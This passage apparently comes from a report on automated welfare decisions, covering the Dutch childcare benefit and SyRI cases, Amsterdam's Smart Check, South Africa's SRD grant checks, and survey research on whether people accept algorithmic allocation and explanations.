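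### The Netherlands: one mistake, a year's benefit

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and settles the exact amount later. From 2013 it used a predictive model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory. According to Amnesty International, the officials were not told why an application had received a high score.

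The worst harm came after an official found a mistake. Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the state pays €10,000, and the parents pay only €1,800 of their €2,000 share. A proportionate rule would reduce the benefit by a sixtieth, or about €167. The tax authority instead held that parents who had not paid their full share were entitled to none of the benefit, and demanded all €10,000 back. Missing paperwork could have the same result. Families who had claimed for several years faced debts of tens of thousands of euros.

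The authority also sometimes suspected people without using a model. In 2014 it stopped the benefits of about 300 families because it suspected the childminding agency they used. Officials decided this for the whole group before they had evidence against each family.

Parents appealed, but the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. The parents' lawyer Eva González Pérez, two members of parliament, and journalists at RTL Nieuws and *Trouw* kept raising the issue. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The cabinet resigned the following month.

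The state has since offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognises as a victim, and by 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000. Some had lost their homes or jobs. Statistics Netherlands found that the authorities had placed about 2,000 children of affected parents in care, but this figure does not show how many of those placements the debts caused.

The model's use of nationality helped decide whom officials investigated, which made the harm discriminatory. But a model that ignored nationality would still have sent some parents who had made small mistakes to officials who demanded all the money back. Those parents needed a different repayment rule, which the Council of State could have given them years earlier.

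### How often a fraud flag is right

Fraud models can also flag more honest claims than fraudulent ones, even when they are accurate. If 1 per cent of 1,000,000 claims are fraudulent, a test that catches 90 per cent of the frauds and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest claims will flag 9,000 fraudulent claims and 49,500 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
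| Honest | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 58,500 people flagged, 9,000 (15 per cent) have committed fraud. Most of the people flagged are honest because honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1. If 10 per cent of claims were fraudulent, 67 per cent of the people flagged by the same test would have committed fraud (90,000 out of 135,000).

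The test is still useful, because each check is about 15 times more likely to find fraud than a check on a claim picked at random, where the rate is 1 per cent. Whether the test is acceptable depends largely on what happens after it flags a claim. An honest claimant loses little if an official looks at the file and closes it. But if the agency stops payment until claimants prove that their claims are genuine, 49,500 honest people lose their income for a time so that the agency can catch 9,000 frauds.

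### A secret fraud model and a public one

Claimants and judges can do this arithmetic only if the government tells them how the model works and how often it is wrong. The Dutch government refused to disclose this for SyRI (System Risk Indication). A 2014 law allowed public bodies to use SyRI to combine their records on people's work, taxes, housing, debts and benefits and find addresses with a higher risk of fraud. They used it in poorer neighbourhoods. In Rotterdam, residents protested with the help of the trade union federation FNV, and the mayor halted the city's project in 2019.

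Civil rights groups, the FNV and two well-known writers sued the state. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but they objected that it had disclosed neither the risk model nor the indicators, so outsiders could not check whether the system discriminated. The government did not appeal. Because the court did not have to find that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone, the ruling is useful to people who suspect a model is biased but cannot prove it.

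Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a model that gave each application for social assistance a risk score based on 15 characteristics, leaving out nationality and gender. The city published information about the model, hired outside reviewers and consulted a council that represents benefit recipients. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and *Trouw* reconstructed the experiment in a 2025 investigation.

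The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. They found that the first version wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones, even though it did not use nationality. Other characteristics can stand in for one that the developers leave out. They reduced the gap by giving different weights to cases in the training data.

The recipients' council still opposed the project, but the city ran a three-month pilot in 2023 on about 1,600 real applications. The bias came back in another form, as the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did, without being better at picking out the applications that deserved investigation. The city dropped the project after the pilot.

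The city's consultation did not win over the people it consulted. They objected to scoring poor applicants for suspicion at all, so correcting the differences between groups could not satisfy them. The pilot did stop an ineffective model before it affected many people. The pilot's few months and 1,600 applications were enough to show that the model was not clearly better than staff, but they leave much uncertainty about the size of the differences between groups.

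### South Africa: any deposit counts as income

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant began in May 2020 as pandemic relief for unemployed adults. It now pays 370 rand a month to people aged 18 to 59 with little or no income. Applicants apply online, and the social security agency, SASSA, runs two automated checks. It looks for them in government databases on tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and civil records. It also asks banks whether more than 624 rand reached the applicant's accounts that month, so a single deposit can decide the application. The regulations call these checks a proxy means test, but unlike the formulas used in Indonesia and Niger, they do not estimate consumption.

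Suppose a woman with no income receives R650 from her sister to buy medicine for their mother. The bank check treats the money as hers, so she fails it. If she transfers the money to her brother because he lives nearer to the pharmacy, he may fail too, since the system can count the same money in two accounts.

The databases have a different fault, which is that people stay on the unemployment insurance or student aid lists after their payments have ended, so the agency rejects them. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, according to the High Court judgment on the grant, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). The judge, Leonard Twala, thought it absurd to expect applicants to correct the government's own records.

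The applicants in the case were the Institute for Economic Justice (IEJ), a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants. They cited a 2021 estimate that the system had wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or about 35 per cent. That estimate relied on officials' remarks that the unemployment data were one to two years old, and on how often South Africans change jobs. It suggests that the problem was large, but it is not a count of rejected people.

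Rejected applicants could appeal online, but the rules barred them from submitting any information they had not given when they applied, so the woman in the example could not show the tribunal a message from her sister. The applicants' lawyers later told the appeal court that 99 per cent of appeals failed (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). The high failure rate is weak evidence that the original decisions were sound, because the tribunal was looking at the same faulty records.

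People lost the grant because of a lower income limit as well as automation. When new regulations took effect in April 2022, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million in a month. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an explainer by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, attributes a drastic reduction in recipients to the updated digital process, but the regulations also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350. After another lawsuit, the government raised the limit to R624, and in March 2023 it approved 8.3 million applications. These figures don't show how much of the fall was due to the checks and how much to the lower limit.

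The National Treasury defended the checks as the only practical way to protect public money in a programme of this size. It argued that a wider appeal process could correct mistakes, and that ignoring gifts and loans would raise the cost of the grant by up to R60 billion a year. Twala agreed that the state needs safeguards against fraud and may ask applicants where their money comes from, but he objected to the purpose and effect of these checks. The government estimated that 18.3 million people qualified but budgeted for 10.5 million, and he concluded that it was using the checks to keep the number of recipients down.

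In January 2025 the judge struck down the database and bank checks. He defined income as regular money from work, business or investments, and ruled that people must be able to apply at SASSA's offices and present new evidence on appeal. He also ordered a plan to raise the grant and the income limit, but left the amounts to the government.

The order has not taken effect while the government appeals. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that at the hearing on 25 August 2026 the Treasury said the ruling could cost up to R139 billion a year, and judges asked whether people who could not afford a phone should have to apply online. Paying the present R370 to all 18.3 million people would cost about R81 billion, so the Treasury's figure must assume a larger grant, more recipients or both.

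As of 25 November, the Supreme Court of Appeal had still not given judgment on the SRD grant, according to Damons's *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (2026). About 8 million people receive the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028, and a permanent replacement is on hold until the court rules. In *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), the IEJ accuses the Treasury of pressing SASSA to apply the same kind of checks to grants for children, disabled people and older people. The IEJ is a party to the case, but if it is right, the disputed method is spreading while the courts consider whether it is lawful.

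### Which failures were technical

Better software would have prevented little of this harm. Robodebt's arithmetic was correct, but it did not use what people actually earned in each fortnight, which was the legal basis for benefits. In South Africa, fresher databases would have spared many people, but an up-to-date bank record would still have shown the sister's R650. The Dutch childcare model's use of nationality was a real technical and legal fault, but officials and judges were responsible for the repayment rule. The court ruled against SyRI because of its secrecy.

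Smart Check is the only one of these cases where the model itself was the main problem, and testing exposed it. A similar test of Robodebt, comparing a sample of averaged debts with payslips, would have shown that the debts were wrong but not that they were unlawful. That was a question for lawyers, whose advice the government already had. The South African checks could pass a test of whether they report deposits correctly and still reject eligible people.

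Complaint channels failed in different ways in the three countries. Australian claimants could win their cases, but this did not change the rule. Dutch parents could appeal to the highest court, but it upheld the rule for years. South Africans could appeal but could not submit the evidence they needed. The Australian and Dutch governments continued their practices long after learning of serious problems, and the South African government, which also knew of such problems, has not yet stopped.

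Robodebt and the South African checks applied fixed rules to records at great speed and used no predictive model, so a law that regulated only AI would not have covered either.

### Disputes in 2026

Australia is now arguing about how to set budgets in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for people with disabilities. Planners have set these budgets using reports from doctors and therapists. Under the government's new approach, an assessor interviews the person using a standard questionnaire, and a computer converts the answers into a budget. In December 2025 the *Guardian* reported that staff would not be able to change the amount, and that the appeals tribunal could order a new assessment but not set a different budget.

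Critics have compared the plan to Robodebt. Weisenberger (2026), in *Human v Algorithm. NDIS wrecking ball misses target*, warns that taking people out of the process will damage lives. She interviewed plan managers, who handle participants' budgets and have a stake in the reforms because the minister intends to limit that work to a chosen panel of firms.

The comparison with Robodebt is only partly fair. Robodebt overstated people's earnings, and a payslip could disprove the figure. No document shows what a disabled person's budget should be, so an error is much harder to prove. A formula might also treat similar people more consistently than planners do. But that consistency makes the limits on the tribunal more worrying, because if someone's needs do not fit the questionnaire, reassessing them with it will probably give a similar answer.

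In Britain, the dispute is about whom officials choose to investigate. The Department for Work and Pensions has been testing a machine-learning model that picks claims for review in Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. It already uses a model to flag suspicious requests for advance payments. The department's analysis of the advance-payments model, obtained by the campaign group Public Law Project in 2024, found statistically significant differences in outcomes by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Officials judged the system reasonable and proportionate, partly because a member of staff makes the final decision.

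The base rate is higher in Universal Credit than in the example with 1 per cent fraud. Overpayments from fraud and error made up nearly 10 per cent of Universal Credit spending in 2024–25. If one claim in ten were wrong, about two thirds of the people flagged by the test in the example would have wrong claims. This is only an illustration, because the share of money overpaid is not the same as the share of claims that are wrong, and many of the errors are honest mistakes.

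A review can harm claimants even when a person makes the decision. Officials ask for documents such as bank statements and can stop payments to people who do not send them. An honest claimant who is ill or misses the message can lose money because the model selected the claim, before anyone has found anything wrong with it.

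## Whether people prefer an algorithm to a person, a queue or a lottery

Most of the people who fought Robodebt or the South African grant checks had lost money because of them, so researchers use surveys to learn what everyone else thinks and to compare algorithms with other ways of allocating the same good. The results conflict. In *Resource Allocation by Algorithms: People Prefer Almost Any Alternative* (*AI & Society*, 2026), over 1,400 participants rated five ways of allocating five goods, and algorithms came near the bottom. But when Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, asked 4,378 American parents how schools should allocate scarce tutoring, most thought an algorithm fairer than whichever alternative they were shown.

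Much of the earlier research gave reason to expect hostility to algorithms. Psychologists speak of algorithm aversion when people rate an algorithm lower, or choose it less often, than an alternative decision-maker that is no better. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey popularized the term with experiments in which people forecast, for example, how well business students would do. Participants who had watched a statistical model make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. Jennifer Logg and colleagues later found the reverse in other tasks, where people gave more weight to advice if they thought it came from an algorithm.

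Forecasts can be checked against outcomes, but there is usually no agreed answer to who should get a tutor or a liver. A parent who prefers a counsellor to a model is therefore not necessarily making a mistake. Calling this preference "algorithm aversion" assumes that the counsellor is no better at the job, an assumption that surveys on allocation mostly do not test.

### Who should get a tutor

Johnson and Zhang ran a vignette experiment, a survey that describes a case, varies one feature at random and compares the answers. Parents read about a school district that wanted to give tutors to pupils whose learning the pandemic had set back, but could not afford enough tutors. The district was considering a predictive model that estimated which pupils would have to repeat ninth grade. Depending on the version parents read, the district already let school counsellors choose the pupils, relied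 on requests from parents, applied a simple rule with an income cut-off, or held a weighted lottery. Every method took account of family finances and school results.

In November 2021, the survey organisation NORC put the questions to a panel recruited at random from American households, including some without internet access. Parents said which of the two methods they thought was fairer and how sure they were.

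| Method the algorithm would replace | Parents who thought the algorithm fairer | Average answer (1 = old method definitely fairer, 5 = algorithm definitely fairer) |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellors' judgement or parents' requests | 54–56% | 3.1 |
| Simple rule | 61% | 3.2 |
| Weighted lottery | 81% | 3.6 |

Most of these preferences were weak. When people compared the algorithm with counsellors or with parents' requests, their average answer was barely above the neutral point of 3. Even when they compared it with the lottery, the average was closer to neutral than to certainty.

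The averages also hide large differences between groups. The next table shows the share of each group that thought the algorithm fairer.

| Compared with | College degree | High school or less | Liberal | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents' requests | 70% | 40% | 62% | 32% |
| Counsellors' judgement | 64% | 48% | 58% | 52% |
| Simple rule | 67% | 59% | 62% | 66% |
| Weighted lottery | 83% | 80% | 81% | 81% |

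The less educated parents trusted a system based on requests most, nearly the opposite of what Johnson and Zhang had expected. Earlier research on American schools had found that better-off parents are good at getting what they ask for, which gave poorer parents reason to distrust such a system. The researchers had also expected race to matter, but found few consistent differences.

In their written explanations, nearly all the parents who brought up targeting wanted tutors to go to the pupils who needed them most, but they disagreed about who or what could best identify those pupils. Parents who chose the algorithm liked that it had no personal knowledge of the child, since a counsellor's feelings could get in the way and some of the neediest children have nobody to speak up for them. Parents who chose counsellors or requests thought this lack of knowledge was the problem. One wrote that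 a model "doesn't SEE what's going on" in a child's life. Some conservative parents added that asking for help was a good sign, because a tutor would be wasted on a family that was not committed.

### When parents learned that the model was biased

Every parent then read an update saying that the district had used the model for a year and found that it never recommended a tutor for pupils whose families moved often. The model had no grades or test scores from their previous districts, so it wrongly rated them as low need. Many of these pupils came from poorer families. Johnson and Zhang based the example on a real weakness of student records.

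Before the update, 63 per cent of parents called the algorithm fairer. Afterwards, 43 per cent recommended that the district use it. These were different questions, and a parent can think a method fairer but still advise against it because of cost or trouble. Every parent who answered the second question had already read about the bias, so the 20-point gap cannot be attributed to the bias alone.

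Most parents who had called the algorithm fairer still supported it after learning that the model failed some of the poorest children, though 37 per cent of them then recommended against using it. About 40 per cent of all parents therefore supported it both times, and the other 3 points or so of final support must have come from people who had first preferred the old method.

Among parents who initially supported the model, those closest to the harm were the most likely to turn against it. About 44 per cent of those with a high school education or less did so, compared with 34 per cent of those with a degree. The gap by income was similar, with 44 per cent of parents with incomes under $30,000 changing their minds and 36 per cent of those with incomes over $100,000. Liberals were not significantly more likely than conservatives, in statistical terms, to change their minds. Johnson and Zhang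 worry that this pattern helps biased systems survive, because the people with the most influence are the least moved by the evidence. Similarly, in Amsterdam, the council representing benefit recipients opposed the Smart Check model while the city was still keen to try it.

However, parents learned from the update about a flaw in the model but nothing about the flaws of counsellors, who may also overlook a child who has just arrived. Parents also could not choose the obvious fix of having a person review any pupil whose records were missing.

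### Ratings and paired choices

The two surveys may conflict because participants in *Resource Allocation by Algorithms* rated the methods, whereas the parents in Johnson and Zhang's survey had to pick one of two. The same opinions can give opposite results in the two formats. If most parents slightly prefer an algorithm and a minority strongly prefers a counsellor, more parents will pick the algorithm even though the counsellor may have the higher average rating.

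| | Rating of algorithm | Rating of counsellor | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six parents | 6 | 5 | Algorithm |
| Four parents | 1 | 7 | Counsellor |
| Average | 4.0 | 5.8 | Algorithm, by 6 to 4 |

The algorithm wins the vote and loses badly on average, because a majority slightly prefers it and a minority can't stand it.

Johnson and Zhang's data show little sign of such a minority. If both camps were equally sure, with answers averaging 0.9 points from neutral, a 55 to 45 split would give an average of 3 + 0.9 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 3.09, close to the actual averages of 3.07 and 3.12 for the two personal methods. The same calculation gives 3.20 for the simple rule, where the actual average was 3.17, and 3.56 for the lottery, where it was 3.57. Parents who disliked the algorithm seem to have been about as sure as those who liked it.

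The format could also matter because a parent who thinks both methods are bad must still pick one in a paired choice, while a rating would show that the parent dislikes both. Researchers can learn more by combining choices and ratings, as Keßler and Krumpal (2025) did in *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*. Their 1,998 participants, from a broad international public, chose which patients should get treatment when there was not enough for everyone. The researchers randomly varied the patients' characteristics to see which ones affected the choices. The same people also rated the fairness of several triage procedures, so Keßler and Krumpal could check how these ratings related to the choices.

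### Lotteries, open and hidden

In Johnson and Zhang's experiment, 54 per cent of parents thought an algorithm fairer than a counsellor, and 81 per cent thought the same algorithm fairer than a lottery. An algorithm's popularity in a survey therefore depends heavily on the alternatives offered. It will look worse beside several trusted kinds of human judgement than beside a lottery and a crude rule.

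Parents' main objection to the lottery was waste. Several pointed out that it could give a tutor to a child who did not need one. Johnson and Zhang cite work on public housing lotteries by Natália Bueno and colleagues, which points to the same complaint. Philosophers often recommend lotteries because they leave no room for favouritism, and public bodies have used them widely. *Lottery or Triage?* (Thomas, Roope and colleagues, 2025), a survey experiment across several countries on the allocation of Covid-19 vaccines, lists military drafts, American hunting permits, and places at English secondary schools and Dutch medical schools as examples.

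But the 81 per cent figure is a poor guide to what people think of those school lotteries. Pupils who need tutoring differ in how much they need it, so a lottery ignores information that people think relevant. In a school match, the lottery only breaks ties. Parents may still object to luck, but they can't object that a random number has overridden a known difference in need.

Part of the objection to lotteries seems to be to the drawing of lots itself. Bouacida and Foucart's *Rituals of Reason* reports two experiments in which people chose a procedure for giving a reward to half of a group. They could choose an explicit lottery or a procedure that was just as unpredictable and had the same success rate, but involved no drawing of lots. People tended to avoid the explicit lottery, particularly when the other procedure resembled a contest of merit. One of the experiments, run on 14 August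 2023, had 600 participants, all American residents, recruited to be representative of the country. Since everyone had an even chance under either procedure, worry about waste could not explain the preference. People seem to have wanted the result to look as though there was a reason for it.

An earlier experiment with real money suggests that an algorithm can give that appearance. For *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2022) recruited 362 people, with an average age of 25, through a laboratory at the University of Hamburg. Participants earned tokens through luck in a coin toss, effort in counting zeros against the clock, and talent in a reasoning puzzle. The researchers then paired them up, and a third party could leave each kind of token where it was, split it evenly or give it all to one player. In some sessions, players chose whether a person or an algorithm would decide.

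The human decision-maker was another participant, told only to "make a fair decision" and paid a flat €10. The players learned that the algorithm drew on a survey of several hundred people who had been asked what a fair distribution would be. Both descriptions were true. Players chose the algorithm about 63 per cent of the time.

The players did not learn that the program treated the survey answers as probabilities. If one player had earned 100 tokens by effort and the other none, 76 per cent of those surveyed wanted to leave the tokens alone and 22 per cent wanted to split them, so the program chose each option with those probabilities. Two pairs with identical earnings could therefore get different results by chance. In effect the players were choosing a weighted lottery over a person, but the description they were given mentioned survey data and fairness and not the random draw.

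Players in Chugunova and Luhan's experiment rated the algorithm's decisions as fair as people's but were slightly less satisfied with them. They most disliked decisions that did not reward effort, divide everything equally or follow any other principle. The program produced more of these because it drew its answers at random, which the players did not notice.

### A person who might be biased

Chugunova and Luhan had expected people to prefer the algorithm because they feared that a human decision-maker would be biased. To test this, they first asked all players to choose between a painting by Klee and one by Kandinsky, a method psychologists use to create mild loyalty between strangers. In some sessions, each player then learned which painting the other player and the human decision-maker had preferred. This made no difference to their choices. Players chose the algorithm 63 per cent of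 the time when the human shared their taste but not the other player's, and 65 per cent when the human shared the other player's taste but not theirs.

People respond strongly when researchers tell them outright that a human decision-maker is biased. In three online experiments published in 2022, 369 people imagined applying for a job, a loan and a university place, and facing a round of lay-offs. They chose whether their case would be decided by an AI that ignored characteristics such as race, age and class, or by a person who favoured people with some of those characteristics. When the person's bias would help them, 63 per cent chose the person, compared with 19 per cent when it would hurt them. When they knew that the person was biased but not in which direction, 63 per cent chose the AI.

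The pattern was different when there was no hint of bias. In another of these experiments, 119 people compared a company where a manager would judge their application with one where an AI would. On average they thought the AI was more impartial, but 77 per cent chose the manager. They also thought they had a better chance of getting the job with the manager, and one participant remarked that a machine would miss their charm. People seem to approve of impartiality in general but to be less eager to be judged impartially themselves.

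In the last experiment, people imagined that others in their profession either respected them or looked down on them. Those who imagined being looked down on were about twice as likely to want an AI to interview them, but only 41 per cent did.

Johnson and Zhang's poorer parents do not fit this account. If research on schools is right, counsellors and requests work against them, so they should have been the keenest on the algorithm. One difference is that researchers told participants in the online experiments that the human was biased, while parents had to rely on what they knew of real counsellors, and perhaps of real computer systems. Parents may also have been less confident than sociologists that a model would treat their children better.

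### Livers and vaccines

The good being allocated could also explain part of the conflict, since many people are happier to leave calculation to a machine than judgements about a person. In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) asked nationally representative samples in six countries about ten decisions, most of which involved a serious risk. A strong majority in every country wanted a human to decide. If resistance depended only on the stakes, it should be even greater for organs than for tutoring.

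The evidence on organs is thin. For *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (2023), Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues surveyed 172 British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questions. Of these, 69 per cent found it acceptable to use AI to allocate livers. Respondents expected AI to be more consistent and less biased than people, and ranked accuracy, impartiality and consistency above empathy and being able to follow the reasoning. They worried most that AI would dehumanise health care and miss important nuances in individual cases.

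The researchers call the survey a pilot. Its 172 participants were paid volunteers on a website, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about seven points either way. Participants also judged the AI without comparing it with alternatives, so some who found it acceptable might still have preferred a committee of doctors.

A predictive model has ranked most British liver patients since 2018, so the question put to the participants was less hypothetical than it sounds. The model is a set of statistical formulas, not the kind of AI they probably had in mind, but the objection about nuance applies to both. The participants' criteria overlap with the official ones on urgency, survival and years of life gained. They also wanted to consider past and future drinking, which the British score does not use to judge conduct. Most thought crime, gender, social disadvantage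 and future contribution to society were irrelevant.

The most practically important answer was about organ donation. Some 73 per cent said that the use of AI would not make them less likely to donate. The other 27 per cent are a large group for a system that depends on consent. If a fifth of them refused, and they were otherwise as likely to donate as anyone else, donations would fall by about 5 per cent, enough to cancel a 5 per cent gain in years of life from each organ. However, survey answers are weak evidence of what people or their families would do in a hospital, and they could err in either direction.

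A German experiment suggests that people can care more about who receives a vaccine than about whether a person or a computer allocates it. In *Using automated decision-making (ADM) to allocate Covid-19 vaccinations?* (2021), 1,602 Germans read that either people or an automated system had given priority to either teachers or prisoners. Participants judged the decision more legitimate if they wanted the chosen group to have the vaccine, and this was equally true whether people or a computer had decided. Their general trust in automated systems also made a difference.

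### Descriptions, samples and dates

"Algorithm" can mean anything from a published points table to a commercial system that nobody outside the company understands, and if a survey doesn't specify which, people may imagine the worst version. Johnson and Zhang told parents what their model predicted and what information it used. The Hamburg players knew that their algorithm was built from other people's views of fairness. Both descriptions were favourable, and people preferred the algorithm in both studies.

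Experiments that vary the description support this explanation. In the surveys behind *Do People Like Algorithms?*, a short account of the data that an algorithm relied on changed the choices of a large share of people, even when the researchers also praised the human alternative. At least a third kept the same preference, for the algorithm or the human, whatever such information they received. Among the rest, a sentence or two of description can change enough choices that a majority may become a minority. Kaiser and colleagues also gave some participants a short account of the algorithm's data, yet human deciders kept their overall majority, so a good description does not guarantee majority support for the algorithm when the risks are serious.

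Results also depend on who is surveyed. Johnson and Zhang point out that nearly all earlier studies used people who sign up for online surveys, and that such samples lean liberal. In their own data, that lean would be enough to reverse a result, because 62 per cent of liberals but only 32 per cent of conservatives thought the algorithm fairer than parents' requests. The surveys in *Do People Like Algorithms?*, however, found no lasting demographic differences, including by politics or education, except that men liked algorithms more than women did. A better sample does not by itself make algorithms popular, since Kaiser and colleagues also used representative ones.

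The results more favorable to algorithms are also the older ones. The German vaccine survey and the tutoring survey both date from 2021, a year or more before the release of ChatGPT, and Chugunova and Luhan had finished their sessions by March 2022. Few parents who read about a predictive model in 2021 would have had much experience of AI to compare with the description. The two largest unfavorable results appeared in 2025 and 2026. Opinion may have soured as people learned more about AI, or the later researchers may have asked harsher questions. Comparing different surveys can't show which explanation is right, but repeating the tutoring survey word for word would.

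Of these differences, the alternative on offer and the description of the algorithm have the best evidence, because researchers varied each within a single study and the answers changed. The type of good is a plausible cause, but nobody has isolated it. Johnson and Zhang did not offer a queue either, and one could well have beaten the algorithm where a lottery did not, since surveys about organs have found that people give weight to time spent waiting.

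### When the choice has consequences

Most of these participants had nothing to gain or lose by their answers. Those who did leaned towards the algorithm. They include the Hamburg players, who were choosing who would divide their earnings, and warehouse workers at the Chinese company Alibaba, in a field experiment described by Chugunova and Luhan. Bing Bai and colleagues arranged for the workers to get their lists of items to collect from either a computer terminal or a human manager. The workers thought the computer's lists fairer, and they picked items almost 20 per cent more efficiently with them. The stakes were small, though, and a worker handed a list by a manager may suspect favouritism in a way that a patient facing a surgeon does not.

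Johannes Gogoll and Matthias Uhl found in 2018 that people who could delegate a decision affecting somebody else preferred a person to a machine, and that others financially punished those who chose the machine. In experimental results published in January 2026, however, people were more willing to hand a moral decision to an AI than to another person.

For welfare, the village experiments in Indonesia and Niger are better evidence than questionnaires about imaginary cases. Their opposite results match the division Johnson and Zhang found among American parents, some of whom trusted people who know the family while others feared that such people would favor those close to them.

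## How outcomes, explanations, human review and appeals change acceptance

In Niger's cash programme, almost everyone who got money was very satisfied, and the method of selection affected satisfaction only among those who got nothing. When a public body doesn't have enough for everyone, it can explain its decisions, have a person check them or let people appeal, in the hope that those who miss out will accept the result more readily.

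The theory behind that hope comes largely from the American psychologist Tom Tyler. In the 1980s he interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and the courts, and spoke to about half of them again a year later. Those who thought officials had treated them fairly were more inclined to see the authorities as legitimate, and this mattered more than whether they had got what they wanted. In Tyler's account, people care whether they can have their say, whether officials apply the same rules to everyone and whether officials treat them with respect. They take their treatment as a sign of how much the community values them, so they can lose after a fair hearing without feeling less valued.

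Most of the evidence that fair procedures make people more willing to accept a result is correlational. Researchers ask the same people whether the procedure was fair and whether they accept the result. If losing makes people think less of the procedure, the two answers will be correlated even if the procedure had no effect on acceptance. Experiments that assign wins and losses at random can measure how much losing lowers people's opinion of the procedure.

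### Winning and losing

In *AI Resource Allocation*, Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) had 929 people in Germany use a supposed AI system that allocated work tasks, working-time arrangements, allotment gardens and kindergarten places. Participants entered their preferences, waited while 40 imaginary others did the same, and then learned what they had received. Each got their preferred option in two of the four cases, picked at random. Participants also rated how "mechanical" or "human" each allocation task seemed.

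| Rating | Scale | Gain from getting the preferred option | Gain from seeing the task as more mechanical (by one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the result | 1–5 | 1.44 | 0.11 |
| Fairness of the procedure | 1–5 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Trust in the AI | 1–5 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| Acceptance of the decision | 1–5 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Willingness to use the AI in future | 1–7 | 0.86 | 0.13 |

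Winners and losers dealt with the same system, yet winners rated its procedure 0.83 points fairer. Some of the correlation that supports Tyler must therefore come from results affecting people's opinion of the procedure. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), by Ruotong Wang, Max Harper and Haiyi Zhu, reports that online workers who were told an algorithm had passed them in a qualification test rated it fairer than those told it had failed them. This effect was larger than the effect of describing the algorithm as biased.

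The German participants knew nothing was at stake. They rated the kindergarten case as the least relevant to them, and winning improved how fair they thought the result was slightly more for a garden plot than for a kindergarten place. Real parents would be unlikely to respond this way. Each participant also won twice and lost twice, so they could compare the two experiences directly, which may have exaggerated the difference.

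After a court ended the busing of pupils for racial integration in Charlotte, North Carolina, families listed three schools, and a lottery decided who got into the oversubscribed ones. Hastings, Kane and colleagues (2007), in *The effect of randomized school admissions on voter participation*, studied 8,085 pupils whose admission to their first-choice school depended only on their lottery number, and matched them to their households' voting records. Overall, losing the lottery had no significant effect on turnout at the school board election of November 2003. Among white families, however, about 38 per cent of losing households voted, compared with 31 per cent of winning ones. A comparison with similar families who had not entered a lottery suggested that losing had raised turnout and winning had not changed it. White pupils who lost were also nearly 6 percentage points more likely to leave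 the district's schools than those who won.

This evidence is about behaviour, but it depends on a subgroup. An earlier draft, *Economic Outcomes and the Decision to Vote* (Hastings, Kane and colleagues, 2005), reported that lottery losers in general were more likely to vote, but the published version does not find this. By a rough calculation from the published estimates, the difference between white and non-white families falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Nobody knows how the losers voted. The sitting chair lost by 402 votes, but most candidates campaigned on budgets and teachers and hardly mentioned the lottery.

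### Explanations

An explanation could help losers by showing them that the decision was not arbitrary and letting them check the facts behind it. Esch and colleagues gave some participants no explanation, some a short account of the factors the AI had considered, and the rest a long technical account with a diagram of a neural network and a table of everybody's preferences. They expected the short account to work best, especially for losers, but found strong evidence that explanations made no difference to any of the five ratings, for winners or losers.

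Reasons specific to the person's own case seem to work better. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) surveyed 4,250 Germans about a mother applying for a daycare place, a refugee asking for a transfer and a student applying for a master's course. Either a person or an automated system had decided each case. Participants saw only the decision, a statement that it followed the applicable regulations, the general criteria, or the criteria and reasons specific to the applicant. For example, the mother might learn that she had missed out because other families lived nearer, or that she would have got the place if she had lived nearer.

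Henning and Langenbach found that specific reasons raised perceived fairness more than any less specific explanation did. They helped automated decisions more than human ones, and in some cases nearly closed the gap in perceived fairness between the two. The lack of such reasons may explain the null result in Esch and colleagues' experiment, where even the long explanation described how the system worked and not why the person had lost. Henning and Langenbach did not vary whether the applicant won, so their experiment can't show whether reasons raise perceived fairness more among those who lose.

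In 2016, René Kizilcec tested how explanations affect trust in an algorithm with 103 students on an online course. Classmates marked the students' essays, and an algorithm adjusted the marks. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they had read an explanation of how the adjustment worked. The explanation made no difference to students who got the grade they expected. Tyler's theory predicts this pattern. However, the fullest explanation, which also gave students the figures behind their own grade, removed the gain in trust. The grades were real, but the sample was small.

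Detailed explanations can lower trust by overloading people or by telling them something unwelcome. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review by Christopher Starke and colleagues, describes a 2019 experiment on dividing goods within a group. Explanations made the algorithm seem fairer when they showed that everyone had done about equally well, and less fair when they showed that some had done better. An agency that publishes its reasons is therefore likely to lose support over some of them.

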